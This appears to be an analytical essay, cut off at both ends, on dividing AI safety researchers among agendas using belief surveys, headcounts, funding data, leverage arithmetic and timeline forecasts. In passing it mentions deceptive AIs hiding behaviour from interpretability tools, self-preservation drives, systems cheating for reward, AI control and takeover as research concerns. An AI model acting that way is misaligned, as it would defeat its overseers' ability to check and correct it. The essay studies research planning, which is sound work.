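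One of the statements, that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, is a crux for interpretability research. Among the readers, 84 per cent agreed with it. The panel's average was almost neutral, at +0.4, but its members disagreed widely. One thought that models would manage this only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave them a great deal of influence over training. Two people who agree about the tools could therefore disagree about how many researchers should work on interpretability, because one trusts the developers more.

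The choice of respondents strongly affected the result for another statement, that work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important at the margin than work on existential risks. Readers disagreed on average (−1.2), while the panel agreed (+1.2). A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and that at least one more focused on extreme suffering. CaML accepted that its panel leaned that way.

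The wording also caused trouble in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), even though footnotes defined terms such as "useless" and "role-playing". One commenter said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and another reversed their position on a question after learning from the comments what the pollsters had meant. When answers to short statements vary widely, some of the variation comes from people interpreting the statements differently.

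### Which beliefs go together

A belief map should also show how beliefs cluster, and the best source on this covers AI experts in general. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Field asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, then looked at which answers went together.

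Respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophes. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, a low threshold, so many respondents presumably hold some beliefs from each cluster.

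The least worried respondents also knew least about safety research. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their basic concepts. But the causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where they would have met these terms whatever they believed.

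The averages for a few of the statements show how far apart the groups are:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
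| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The top row is close to the crux that Krakovna discussed in 2017, whether future systems will resemble present ones. Safety researchers lean towards yes and everyone else towards no. If that is right, recruiting more widely from academia would bring in people who doubt that present systems are the ones to study. However, every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one seventh, so the averages probably come from only seven people. That is enough to suggest which beliefs separate the groups, but not to estimate how common any belief is among safety researchers.

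Surveys of AI researchers in general seem to differ on how worried these researchers are. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey with 4,260 responses. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent alignment or control, while 11 per cent named malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. Yet 77 per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and in the large survey of AI authors that Field cites, roughly 40 per cent put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent.

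All three figures could be true of the same people. A researcher could put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent, think it deserves attention, and still name misinformation as the top worry because it is happening already. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3 per cent as a corrective to AI safety's focus, but their question allowed only one answer, so it did not measure how much respondents worried about anything else. Low response rates also add doubt. Field received replies from about a tenth of the people contacted. If those who agreed about catastrophic risks were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share who agreed would be about 63 per cent instead of 77.

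The most recent large study of experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers harms rather than research. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Between rounds, they saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They rated AI systems with dangerous capabilities as the risk most likely to lead to catastrophe, with a 21.5 per cent chance within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, but $100 billion in losses also counted, which is a much lower threshold than the Summit's.

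These experts also placed concentration of power among the five most severe risks, so concern about it extends beyond the Summit's circle. The study is less helpful for dividing researchers among safety agendas. Its category of dangerous capabilities groups together harm from misuse, misaligned systems and accidents, which the rival camps disagree about. The study also measures how bad the risks are, but not how far research would reduce them.

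### Counting the researchers

The latest count by organisation, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates that 67 organisations had the equivalent of 604 full-time people working on technical AI safety as of September 2025. About 500 more work on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The author made what they called an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work.

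The entries add up to 122 people in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 82 in the safety of language models, 29 in reinforcement learning safety, 11 in AI control and eight in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Another 190 fall under miscellaneous, which mostly means experiments that fit no single heading. But each organisation has only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and all 30 at Google DeepMind as miscellaneous, even though Nanda's interpretability team is there. The 11 people counted under AI control all work at Redwood Research or one tiny organisation, and the figure leaves out everyone who works on control at a large laboratory.

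Readers thought the total was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years had risen since 2022, and inferred that the new count might be missing a third to a half of the field, which would make the true figure between 900 and 1,200. This inference is shaky, because the author had also changed the method. The old method assumed that organisations grow steadily from one person. The new one assumes they have been their present size since they were founded, which raises the estimates for earlier years without implying that anyone is missing from today's count.

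The definition of a safety researcher makes a bigger difference. The count by organisation gives OpenAI 15 safety researchers, so it presumably leaves out most of the post-training staff whom Arb Research includes under iterative alignment. Adding Arb Research's 500 people to the 604, ignoring overlaps, would nearly double the total and cut the share of interpretability from 20 per cent to 11. Whether those 500 belong in the count depends on whether one thinks that making today's models behave is work on the safety of much stronger ones. Optimists and pessimists disagree about this, so no headcount can be neutral between them.

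Arb Research's other estimates are broad ranges: 100 to 200 people on reverse engineering a model's internal workings, 10 to 100 on monitoring models' written reasoning, and 5 to 50 on AI control. These can't be added to get a total because, according to its *Methodology*, the same people and papers can appear under several agendas. Five of the interpretability agendas sum to between 190 and 420 people, but someone who trains sparse autoencoders to catch lies might be counted more than once. Both sources put growth at around 20 per cent a year. If that continued, the 604 would have become about 730 by September 2026.

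### Employers and money

Six employers account for 35 per cent of the 604: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the testing organisation METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). If post-training teams count, the large AI companies dominate the field. Still, Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of all staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them.

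Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of safety funding by research agenda. Arb Research stopped compiling public funding figures in its 2025 review, and Coefficient Giving's yearly totals combine technical safety with other work. Only partial figures are available. Coefficient Giving gave $25 million in grants for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, according to O'Brien and colleagues. It also planned to spend $40 million on a separate call for proposals in 21 areas, including ways a model might hide dangerous behaviour. That averages under $2 million per area, about a thirteenth of the benchmark grants.

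One of the smaller amounts Arb Research lists is just over $1 million from Coefficient Giving for work on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Funding is a poor guide to how many people work on an agenda, because one that trains large models can spend as much on computing as a theory group would spend on several salaries.

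AI companies fund most of the work on iterative alignment, on filters that block harmful requests, and on monitoring models' written reasoning. Coefficient Giving helps fund research on sparse coding, emergent misalignment, reinforcement learning safety, and methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Redwood Research, which developed AI control, has received support from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving also funded Arb Research's review of the field. Agendas with conflicting assumptions therefore often share a funder. This need not make the research alike, since one funder can deliberately back several views, but if Coefficient Giving changed its mind, many agendas could shrink at once.

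### Beliefs and staff compared

The survey categories match the headcount categories only roughly. In the table, "theory" combines the entries for agent foundations, theoretical safety research and provably safe AI from the count by organisation. The scores are for one representative area of each kind of research.

| Kind of work | Researchers' enthusiasm, 2024 (Berg and colleagues) | Importance and tractability, 2025 (O'Brien and colleagues) | Full-time staff, 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) |
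|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Highest, with interpretability | 4.14 and 4.20 (evaluation methods) | 100 (17%) |
| Interpretability | Highest, with evaluations | 4.38 and 4.00 (validating and applying methods) | 122 (20%) |
| AI control | No separate figure | 4.00 and 4.25 (untrusted models) | 11 (2%), an undercount |
| Theory | Lowest | No comparable area | 13 (2%) |

Where the comparison is possible, more people work on the agendas that researchers favor. Researchers may have joined these agendas because they believed in them, come to believe in them after joining, or answered the survey with their own work in mind. If all 604 people named their own area as the most promising, interpretability would get 15 times as many votes as agent foundations, whatever the merits of either. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because their survey was anonymous. Employers can also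 strengthen the match by hiring people who already share their views.

The Summit's respondents, by contrast, wanted staffing very different from the present one. Advocacy was among their favourite sub-fields, but the organisations that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* labels as advocacy have 79 people, compared with 604 in technical work. Respondents also wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The only technical organisation in the count with a similar label is Formation Research, whose two people study how a harmful regime could become permanent. Some policy organisations must cover the subject too, but the count would not show this because it labels whole organisations.

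This contrast is probably due more to the different questions than to different beliefs. When asked which work is promising, people tend to name work the field already does a lot of, since it has produced most of the results, but when asked where to add resources, they tend to name areas that seem to have too few. The same person could rank interpretability first in the 2024 survey and leave technical research out of their three choices at the Summit. A planner who wants to know about marginal value therefore learns more from the Summit's kind of question, provided that respondents are told whether total resources are fixed.

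None of this shows the real sizes of the three camps in the example of 100 researchers. The memos that attendees wrote for the Summit come closest to describing the two larger camps. Some attendees thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought that current models are already misaligned in ways that would be existentially dangerous in more capable ones. Nobody counted how many attendees held each view. The third camp is the fifteen researchers who suspect that the problem is unsolvable. The published results of these surveys don't estimate how many researchers share that suspicion, and the count by organisation has no category for people investigating whether it is correct.

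## Should a belief map set staffing ratios?

Suppose a funder ran the missing survey of every informed safety researcher on the main cruxes and found that 30 per cent expect current training methods to fail on much stronger systems. Under proportional staffing, agendas that depend on this view would get about 30 per cent of the field's researchers. Their share would rise to about 40 per cent if the share of researchers who held this view rose to 40 per cent.

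Proportional staffing is transparent, because anyone can check the survey and redo the arithmetic to see why a camp got fewer places than it wanted. It also protects minorities. If researchers voted for a single agenda, a camp of 30 would lose to a camp of 70 and get no places. In an evenly divided field, one researcher's change of mind could swing that vote and redirect everybody, whereas under proportional staffing it would redirect one person in a field of 100.

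The rule also limits the bias of any single selector, since a programme director who thinks theory is useless would still have to find places for theorists. But a director can still introduce some bias by choosing whom to survey. One who counts only people with published experiments as informed will probably survey few people who believe in theory.

The allocation formula gives the rule some support too, but only if returns are logarithmic, leverage is equal and the survey measures credences.

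### From believers to marginal value

Proportional staffing conflates the share of people who hold a view, the average credence in it, and the marginal value of adding a researcher to it. Suppose a survey counts people as believers if they think a view more likely than not. If 30 people give the view a 90 per cent chance and 70 give it 10 per cent, 30 per cent are believers and the average credence is 34 per cent. If the same 30 give it 55 per cent and the other 70 give it 45, the share of believers is still 30 per cent, but the average credence is 48 per cent. If all 100 give it 30 per cent, there are no believers, so proportional staffing would assign nobody to the view even though everyone takes it seriously.

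A survey can avoid this by asking for probabilities. Turning the average credence into a marginal value takes more information, starting with leverage. Suppose researchers on average give a 50 per cent chance that making advanced AI safe is easy, 35 per cent that it is middling and 15 per cent that it is near-impossible. These three scenarios are much like those Anthropic plans around. Suppose also that leverage is only 0.1 in the easy scenario, where developers would mostly succeed anyway, 1 in the middling one, and 0.2 in the near-impossible one, where some research might still persuade developers to stop in time.

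Suppose also that each agenda helps in only one scenario. Multiplying credence by leverage gives the weights:

- Easy: 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05
- Middling: 0.35 × 1 = 0.35
- Near-impossible: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

If returns are logarithmic, staff should be allocated in proportion to these weights, which add up to 0.43. That puts about 81 per cent of staff on the middling scenario, 7 per cent on the near-impossible one and 12 per cent on the easy one, even though the average researcher gives the easy scenario a 50 per cent chance.

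The next table changes one input at a time. Rounding makes one row add up to 101.

| Inputs | Easy | Middling | Near-impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 81 | 7 |
| All three credences equal | 8 | 77 | 15 |
| Leverage of 0.5 in the easy scenario | 40 | 56 | 5 |
| Leverage of 1 in the near-impossible scenario | 9 | 64 | 27 |
| Square-root returns instead of logarithmic | 2 | 97 | 1 |

Ignoring the survey and making all the credences equal moves only eight of 100 people. Raising the easy scenario's leverage from 0.1 to 0.5 moves 28. In this example, a survey of credences measures the less important input, because the credences differ by a factor of about three and the leverages by a factor of ten.

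Leverage is also very hard to estimate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To calculate the leverage of work against AI takeover, it multiplies the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. People often argue that the shortest timelines have the most leverage because the danger is greater and fewer people are prepared. The note adds that avoiding a takeover is worth less if a handful of people then seize power, which its authors think is more likely if AI arrives suddenly.

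The authors, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, each estimated how good the future would be, with 1 standing for a near-best outcome. Taylor's figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045 are 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and MacAskill's are 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Only the ratios within each set affect staffing. If the three dates were equally likely and research cut the risk equally in each case, both sets would put about 44 of every 100 researchers on the 2035 scenario, even though MacAskill's figures are much lower. However, Taylor and MacAskill add that they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day.

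People who agree about probabilities can therefore disagree about staffing. A commenter on *broad timelines*, a post urging people to take a wide range of dates for advanced AI seriously, accepted most of its argument but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter's main doubt was about work to make the future go well in ways other than preventing takeover, because that work might have more leverage if AI arrives later. A belief map that recorded only the commenter's probabilities would not show why they recommended focusing on short timelines.

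### Where the next researcher should go

The best split applies to the whole field, but a training programme only places newcomers. Suppose the field has 70 researchers preparing for the easy scenario, 25 for the middling one and 5 for the near-impossible one. With logarithmic returns, one more person adds value equal to the scenario's weight divided by the number of researchers already preparing for it. That is about 0.0007 (0.05/70) for the easy scenario, 0.014 (0.35/25) for the middling one and 0.006 (0.03/5) for the near-impossible one. A newcomer therefore does about 20 times as much good on the middling scenario as on the easy one.

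The next 33 newcomers should all prepare for the middling scenario, because its marginal value doesn't fall to 0.006 until all of them have joined. Nobody should join the near-impossible group yet, even though it has 5 per cent of the staff and its ideal share is 7 per cent. A programme that divided its 33 places according to the ideal split would send about four people to the easy scenario, which already has far too many, and one that followed the credences would send about 16.

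*Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* similarly advises donors who want to improve the overall allocation to look for the cause most underfunded by their own values, rather than divide their donations among several causes, as many do. This can go wrong when many people act on it at once. If five programmes with 33 places each all chose the middling scenario without consulting one another, it would gain 165 people. A newcomer would then do over three times as much good on the near-impossible scenario as on the middling one. The programmes could avoid this by announcing their plans or choosing in turn.

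Individual skill can also change where someone should go. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney argues that people with the same credences should still specialise in different timelines. People who already work at leading AI developers or in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and secondary-school students on longer ones. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start at once probably have most leverage if AI arrives soon, while funders have more if it arrives around 2035, because it takes time to use money to train people and build organisations.

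A 2024 survey provides some evidence on how much the choice of person matters. Rethink Priorities asked 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism leaders how much money would make up for hiring their second choice for a junior post instead of their first. The average was about $89,000, compared with $272,000 for leaving the post empty. The best candidate's advantage over the runner-up was about a third of the value of filling the post, and the ratio for senior posts was almost the same. Respondents found these questions difficult, and few of the posts were in AI safety research.

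In the example of the 33 newcomers, even a twofold skill advantage would not justify joining the overcrowded easy group. But once the field is close to its best split, a small advantage should decide where someone works. A planner with only rough weights may do best to correct the biggest imbalances and then let people work where they are most skilled.

### Agendas that serve several views

Proportional staffing is simplest if each agenda depends on one view, but many depend on several or are useful whichever view is true. Arb Research matched the agendas in its review to 13 core problems of AI safety. Twenty-nine address the problem that a system's goals may not carry over to new situations as intended, and 26 address the problem that a superintelligent system could fool its human supervisors. The 13 counts add up to 128 across about 70 agendas, so an agenda addresses nearly two problems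 on average.

An agenda that helps in several scenarios can be worth staffing even if nobody ranks it first. Suppose the field has reached the split of 12, 81 and 7, so one more specialist would make the same expected contribution in any of the three scenarios. A generalist, such as someone who works on monitoring AI agents, may contribute half as much as a specialist in each of the three scenarios, which makes their expected contribution 1.5 times a specialist's. The generalist's expected contribution is larger whenever they contribute more than a third as much as a specialist in each scenario. Work can also help in more than one scenario by accident. Forethought points out that people who prepare for short timelines also build a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

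Other agendas depend on several beliefs being true at once. AI control is most useful if early powerful systems are misaligned and people can still contain them. If 60 per cent of respondents accept the first claim and 50 per cent accept the second, the share who accept both could be from 10 to 50 per cent. A survey that publishes only the totals for each question cannot narrow that range, so a belief map must link each person's answers across questions.

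The more assumptions an agenda needs, the further its chance of success falls below the credence in any one of them. According to *we need breadth first ai safety plans*, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan depends on at least eight conditions. If each had a 90 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. One condition is easier to meet because there are two ways to do it, either aligning an early AI that helps with later ones or spotting misalignment easily. If each way had a 70 per cent chance of working, again independently, at least one would work 91 per cent of the time. When a plan looks this likely to fail, the best use of extra staff may be to develop a second way to meet its weakest condition, even if nobody in the survey names that as their favourite agenda.

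### Respondents who copied each other

A survey of 100 researchers contains fewer than 100 independent opinions. Suppose it finds 70 optimists and 30 pessimists, but 50 of the optimists adopted their view from two well-known colleagues, who also answered. If we exclude the copied answers, 20 optimists and 30 pessimists remain, so the optimists' share falls from 70 to 40 per cent. That correction is probably too large, because the 50 may have compared several people's arguments before deciding whom to trust. Working out the right discount requires knowing who copied whom.

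This kind of copying does seem common. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong said whom they relied on most for predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Some who named themselves may have been reluctant to admit that they relied on someone else.

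*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to explain where their dates come from. In one of its sample answers, the speaker gives a date of 2030 after spending half an hour putting their own numbers into someone else's forecasting model, and says they aren't sure about all its assumptions. The post grants that deference may not always be bad, because people tend to work in groups and the field should have groups doing serious work under different timeline assumptions. A team of ten may work better if its members adopt the leader's view of the future, but a belief map should then count their ten answers as little more than one.

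Respondents could also give a separate estimate that ignores other people's views. The commenter on *broad timelines* usually reports something close to such an estimate "to avoid deference cascades", in which people copy opinions that were themselves copies. Including those views makes the commenter's range of dates a bit wider and the median later. The commenter admits that the two estimates are hard to separate, because even the independent one came from talking to many people. Someone deciding what to work on should still consider other people's judgement, so a survey would need to ask for both estimates.

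### More at the margin or a larger share

The wording of a question about resources also affects what a planner can learn from it. Respondents at the February 2026 Summit said whether each risk should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin". Rethink Priorities instead asked what percentage of its financial resources the effective altruism community should devote to each cause over the next five years. The average answer for AI safety was 26.8 per cent, and individual answers ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent.

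A planner can't convert either answer into the other without knowing what respondents think the present share is. Someone who says 27 per cent wants an increase if they believe AI safety now gets 20 per cent, and a cut if they believe it gets 40. Someone who says "more" could want 21 per cent or 80. Two people who both want 5 per cent of researchers to work on theory could give opposite answers to the marginal question if one thinks 2 per cent do now and the other thinks 10 per cent do.

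O'Brien and colleagues avoided some of this by asking about a fixed addition of $10 million, but the size of the addition can affect the ranking. Experts gave access control (limits on who can use a system and what they can do with it) 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that areas like this need larger programmes lasting several years. Security work could therefore rank near the bottom for an extra $10 million but near the top for $200 million. The scores also measure agreement with a statement, so a 4 does not mean twice as much progress as a 2, and a planner can't use the scores as weights in the staffing formula.

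A more useful question would give respondents the current headcount and ask where they would place, say, 50 newcomers if everyone else stayed where they are. Respondents would all start from the same numbers and have to choose between agendas. Asking again with 500 newcomers would show whether any agenda needs a large group to get started.

### Covering assumptions instead of counting believers

Krakovna's aim of covering the range of reasonable assumptions suggests using a belief map to find gaps in research instead. In 2017 she looked for assumptions that hardly anyone was working under, regardless of how many people believed them. One was that general AI would be modular, with many separately trained parts that could check one another, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concentrated on a single unified agent. She also looked at how abstract the work on each problem was.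 She wanted more experiments on systems that cheat to get their reward, because nearly all the existing work was abstract, and more theory on preventing harmful side effects, because nobody had properly formalised what a side effect was.

If returns diminish from the start, this approach has a clear advantage, because the first few people to work under a neglected assumption are likely to add the most. It also helps views that are too new or unfashionable to have many believers. Under proportional staffing, a view with one believer in 200 would get only three of the 604 technical researchers in the latest count, or none if the survey missed that believer.

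The weakness of covering assumptions is that the result depends on how one counts them. If the supporters of modular AI split their assumption into five versions, each version could claim its own team. Proportional staffing avoids this problem because splitting a view also splits its believers, so the view's total staffing stays the same. There are also too many combinations to cover, since ten yes-or-no assumptions can combine in 1,024 ways, which is more than the number of researchers in that count. Somebody has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and that person's worldview will affect the decision.

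Krakovna's own list has a mixed record. It did not include language models, which much of the field now studies. But she recommended tackling each problem both by defining the goal directly and by having systems learn it from data. One of her examples of the second approach was a method that used people's preferences to teach an AI system to do a backflip. Developers later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

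She also mentioned awarding grants by lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter. If 40 proposals passed and a funder could afford ten, a view represented by four of them would win one grant on average, even if the funder found that view implausible. A lottery limits the selector's bias without a survey, but it favours views that produce many proposals. It also ignores what the selector knows about which of the 40 are best.

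A modern map of gaps can be hard to interpret. Arb Research found no agenda that addresses the possibility that any plan that could prevent catastrophe would be too complex for people to understand. It found only one for the possibility that preventing catastrophe would itself require dangerous AI capabilities. These could be neglected assumptions in Krakovna's sense. However, the 13 problems come from one view of the field, and *Methodology* calls the matching of agendas to problems a best guess. A problem may also have no agenda because most researchers reject the assumption behind it, or because nobody knows how to work on it.

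AE Studio, which specialises in neglected approaches, used to spend profits from its consulting business on connecting brains to computers, partly in the hope that enhanced people would be better at solving alignment. As it came to expect advanced AI sooner, it moved towards working directly on alignment agendas that seemed neglected, creative and promising. Neglect is only a reason to look more closely at an agenda, so it matters that these also seemed promising.

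### What a planner can do with a map

A belief map is most useful for finding such gaps if the same survey also records what people work on. If 15 per cent of informed researchers hold a view and hardly anyone works under it, a funder should ask why. There may be too few jobs or no workable project, or the work may have low leverage even if the view is true. The available headcounts sort people by method or employer, so they don't help much with this. Delaney suggests it could be interesting to find out how much of the community's effort currently goes towards each timeline, which would be a good start.

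A map can also show whether a proposed split depends too heavily on one set of beliefs. The next table compares three ways of splitting 100 researchers across the easy, middling and near-impossible scenarios. It shows how many researchers each split effectively wastes, meaning how many fewer would be needed to do as much good under the best split.

| Split | Original leverage (0.1, 1, 0.2) | Easy scenario raised to 0.5 | Near-impossible scenario raised to 1 |
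|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 35, 15 (matches credences) | 37 | 10 | 32 |
| 12, 81, 7 (adjusted for leverage) | 0 | 22 | 17 |
| 25, 60, 15 (compromise) | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Proportional staffing wastes over a third of the field if the original leverage figures are right. But if the easy scenario's leverage is really 0.5, proportional staffing wastes fewer people than the split that adjusts for leverage using the wrong figure. Adjusting with a bad estimate can therefore be worse than not adjusting. The compromise is never the best possible split, but it wastes at most about ten researchers in these three cases.

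A planner could run the same test with each respondent's credences instead of the average, and look for a split that few respondents would consider very wasteful. The planner would still need the leverage figures and the rate of diminishing returns from another source. A survey could ask for those too, but the answers would probably be much less stable than the credences, since even Taylor and MacAskill thought their own answers might differ on another day.

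## How should the split change as evidence arrives and time runs short?

The splits so far assume that the planner decides only once, but a planner who learns something next year can move people then. The value of being able to change course, called option value, can justify putting researchers on an agenda that looks second-best today.

Suppose agenda A yields one unit of value per researcher-year, while agenda B has a 20 per cent chance of yielding three units and otherwise yields nothing. B is worth 0.6 units on average, so if returns are constant, a planner who could never revise the split would assign nobody to B. But five people could spend a year finding out whether B works. They would produce an average of three units on B instead of five on A, so the test loses two units. If B works and 100 other researchers then switch to it for four years, each adds two extra units a year, or 800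 in total. At a 20 per cent chance, the expected gain is 160 units, compared with the two lost on the test.

This expected gain from learning something before deciding is the value of information. It is a reason to spread researchers out even without diminishing returns, but it justifies only a small group. If five people can settle the question, sending 50 would take 45 more away from other work and reveal nothing extra.

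### What reduces the gain

The studies of pivots found that researchers lose momentum when they switch. Some also need years of training. The table shows the expected gain if the 100 researchers produce nothing while they retrain.

| Years left after the test | No retraining | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 130 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

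Where the table shows zero, the 100 would do better to stay on A even if B works. The five testers already know B and could carry on with it, and within a year their extra output would make up for the output lost to the test.

A test can also be wrong. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not B works, a positive result raises the chance that B works only to 50 per cent. With four years left and no retraining, the gain falls from 160 to 64, and with a year of retraining it falls to 16. A test that is right only two times in three adds nothing, because B looks no better than A even after a positive result.

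Tests of safety agendas may often be this weak. A year's work might show that a new training method is practical on today's models without showing that it would work on much stronger ones. A disappointing first year can also mislead, which is why Zollman's models supported keeping a few people on an agenda after early failures.

Karnofsky also wanted to hire specialists in several causes before he knew which worldview was strongest, because his views might change. He had recently changed his mind on three issues that affected which causes looked best, and he thought it very possible that in ten years a worldview other than his current favourite would look much stronger than the rest. Open Philanthropy could then quickly increase its support for the relevant causes, because it would already have people who knew the field and whom it trusted to choose grants.

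The same argument is stronger for researchers than for money, because money can move in a week while researchers need retraining. If a few people who already know B can cut everyone else's retraining from two years to one, the expected gain with four years left rises from 40 to 100, even if the news that B works comes from elsewhere. But the group has to be large enough to teach. Three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda could preserve its ideas, but they could hardly train 100 newcomers in a year.

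### Forecasts of how much time is left

Karnofsky was thinking about the next ten years, but AI safety may have much less time. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

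Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmarks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence for this.

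The group's view had moved several times that year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that by April Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. At that point, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the speed-up they inferred in November.

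Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives. Revising a forecast takes little effort, but moving a researcher can take a year of their time, and a planner who had reassigned people after every update would have lost that time repeatedly. Less time is lost by sending newcomers to whatever the latest evidence favours, and moving established researchers only when the expected gain would still hold after another revision of the forecast.

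### Early results, leverage and slow agendas

Trevor Levin argues for work that produces results early. Levin's example is someone choosing between a policy job now and a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 per cent more effective until 2036. The same calculation applies to a researcher considering retraining.

Levin starts with the AI control researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–32, 20 per cent in 2033–36 and 40 per cent later. Two years of study give up the first 15 points but add 40 per cent to the 45 points for 2029–36. That is a gain of 18 points, so the degree comes out slightly ahead.

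Levin then adjusts for leverage, counting work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–36, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. Early work counts for more because fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and techniques will matter. With these weights, studying loses 45 points and still gains only 18, so it is better to start work at once. Starting at once becomes the better choice when the multiplier for early work exceeds 1.2. Levin adapted the multiplier of three from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and admits it could be totally wrong.

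Levin's adjustment assumes that work matters most in the earliest scenarios, but by Forethought's figures, preventing a takeover is worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. If the two dates are equally likely, someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. Experienced people who can start immediately may manage that, but someone who would still be retraining at the end of 2027 could not.

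Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that the urgent task is to pause or slow development. If they are right, extra time could be worth more than a better split. In the example of agendas A and B, if retraining takes one year, the gain is 20 units with two years left and 100 units with four.

The case for slow agendas depends on the chance that the short forecasts are wrong. Levin thinks research aimed at later dates is at a disadvantage because more people will be available to do it later and because researchers today have to guess what AI development will look like by then. But Forethought points out that delaying some work for longer timelines does harm, and that a dispersed research community is hard to rebuild.

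Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the crucial decisions will be made within two years, and a slow agenda needs four years to produce anything. The slow agenda can help only in the other 30 per cent of cases, so to be the better choice it must do more than 3.3 times as much good in those cases as a fast agenda that is equally useful in both. The first few researchers on a neglected agenda might do that much good, but the hundredth probably would not.

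The November forecast also assumes there will be no deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters are calling for one. If they succeed, the slow agendas will have time to matter. So even a planner who accepts the forecast has a reason to keep a small teaching group on each of the best slow agendas, while most newcomers join work that could help by 2028.

### How much research can AI systems do?

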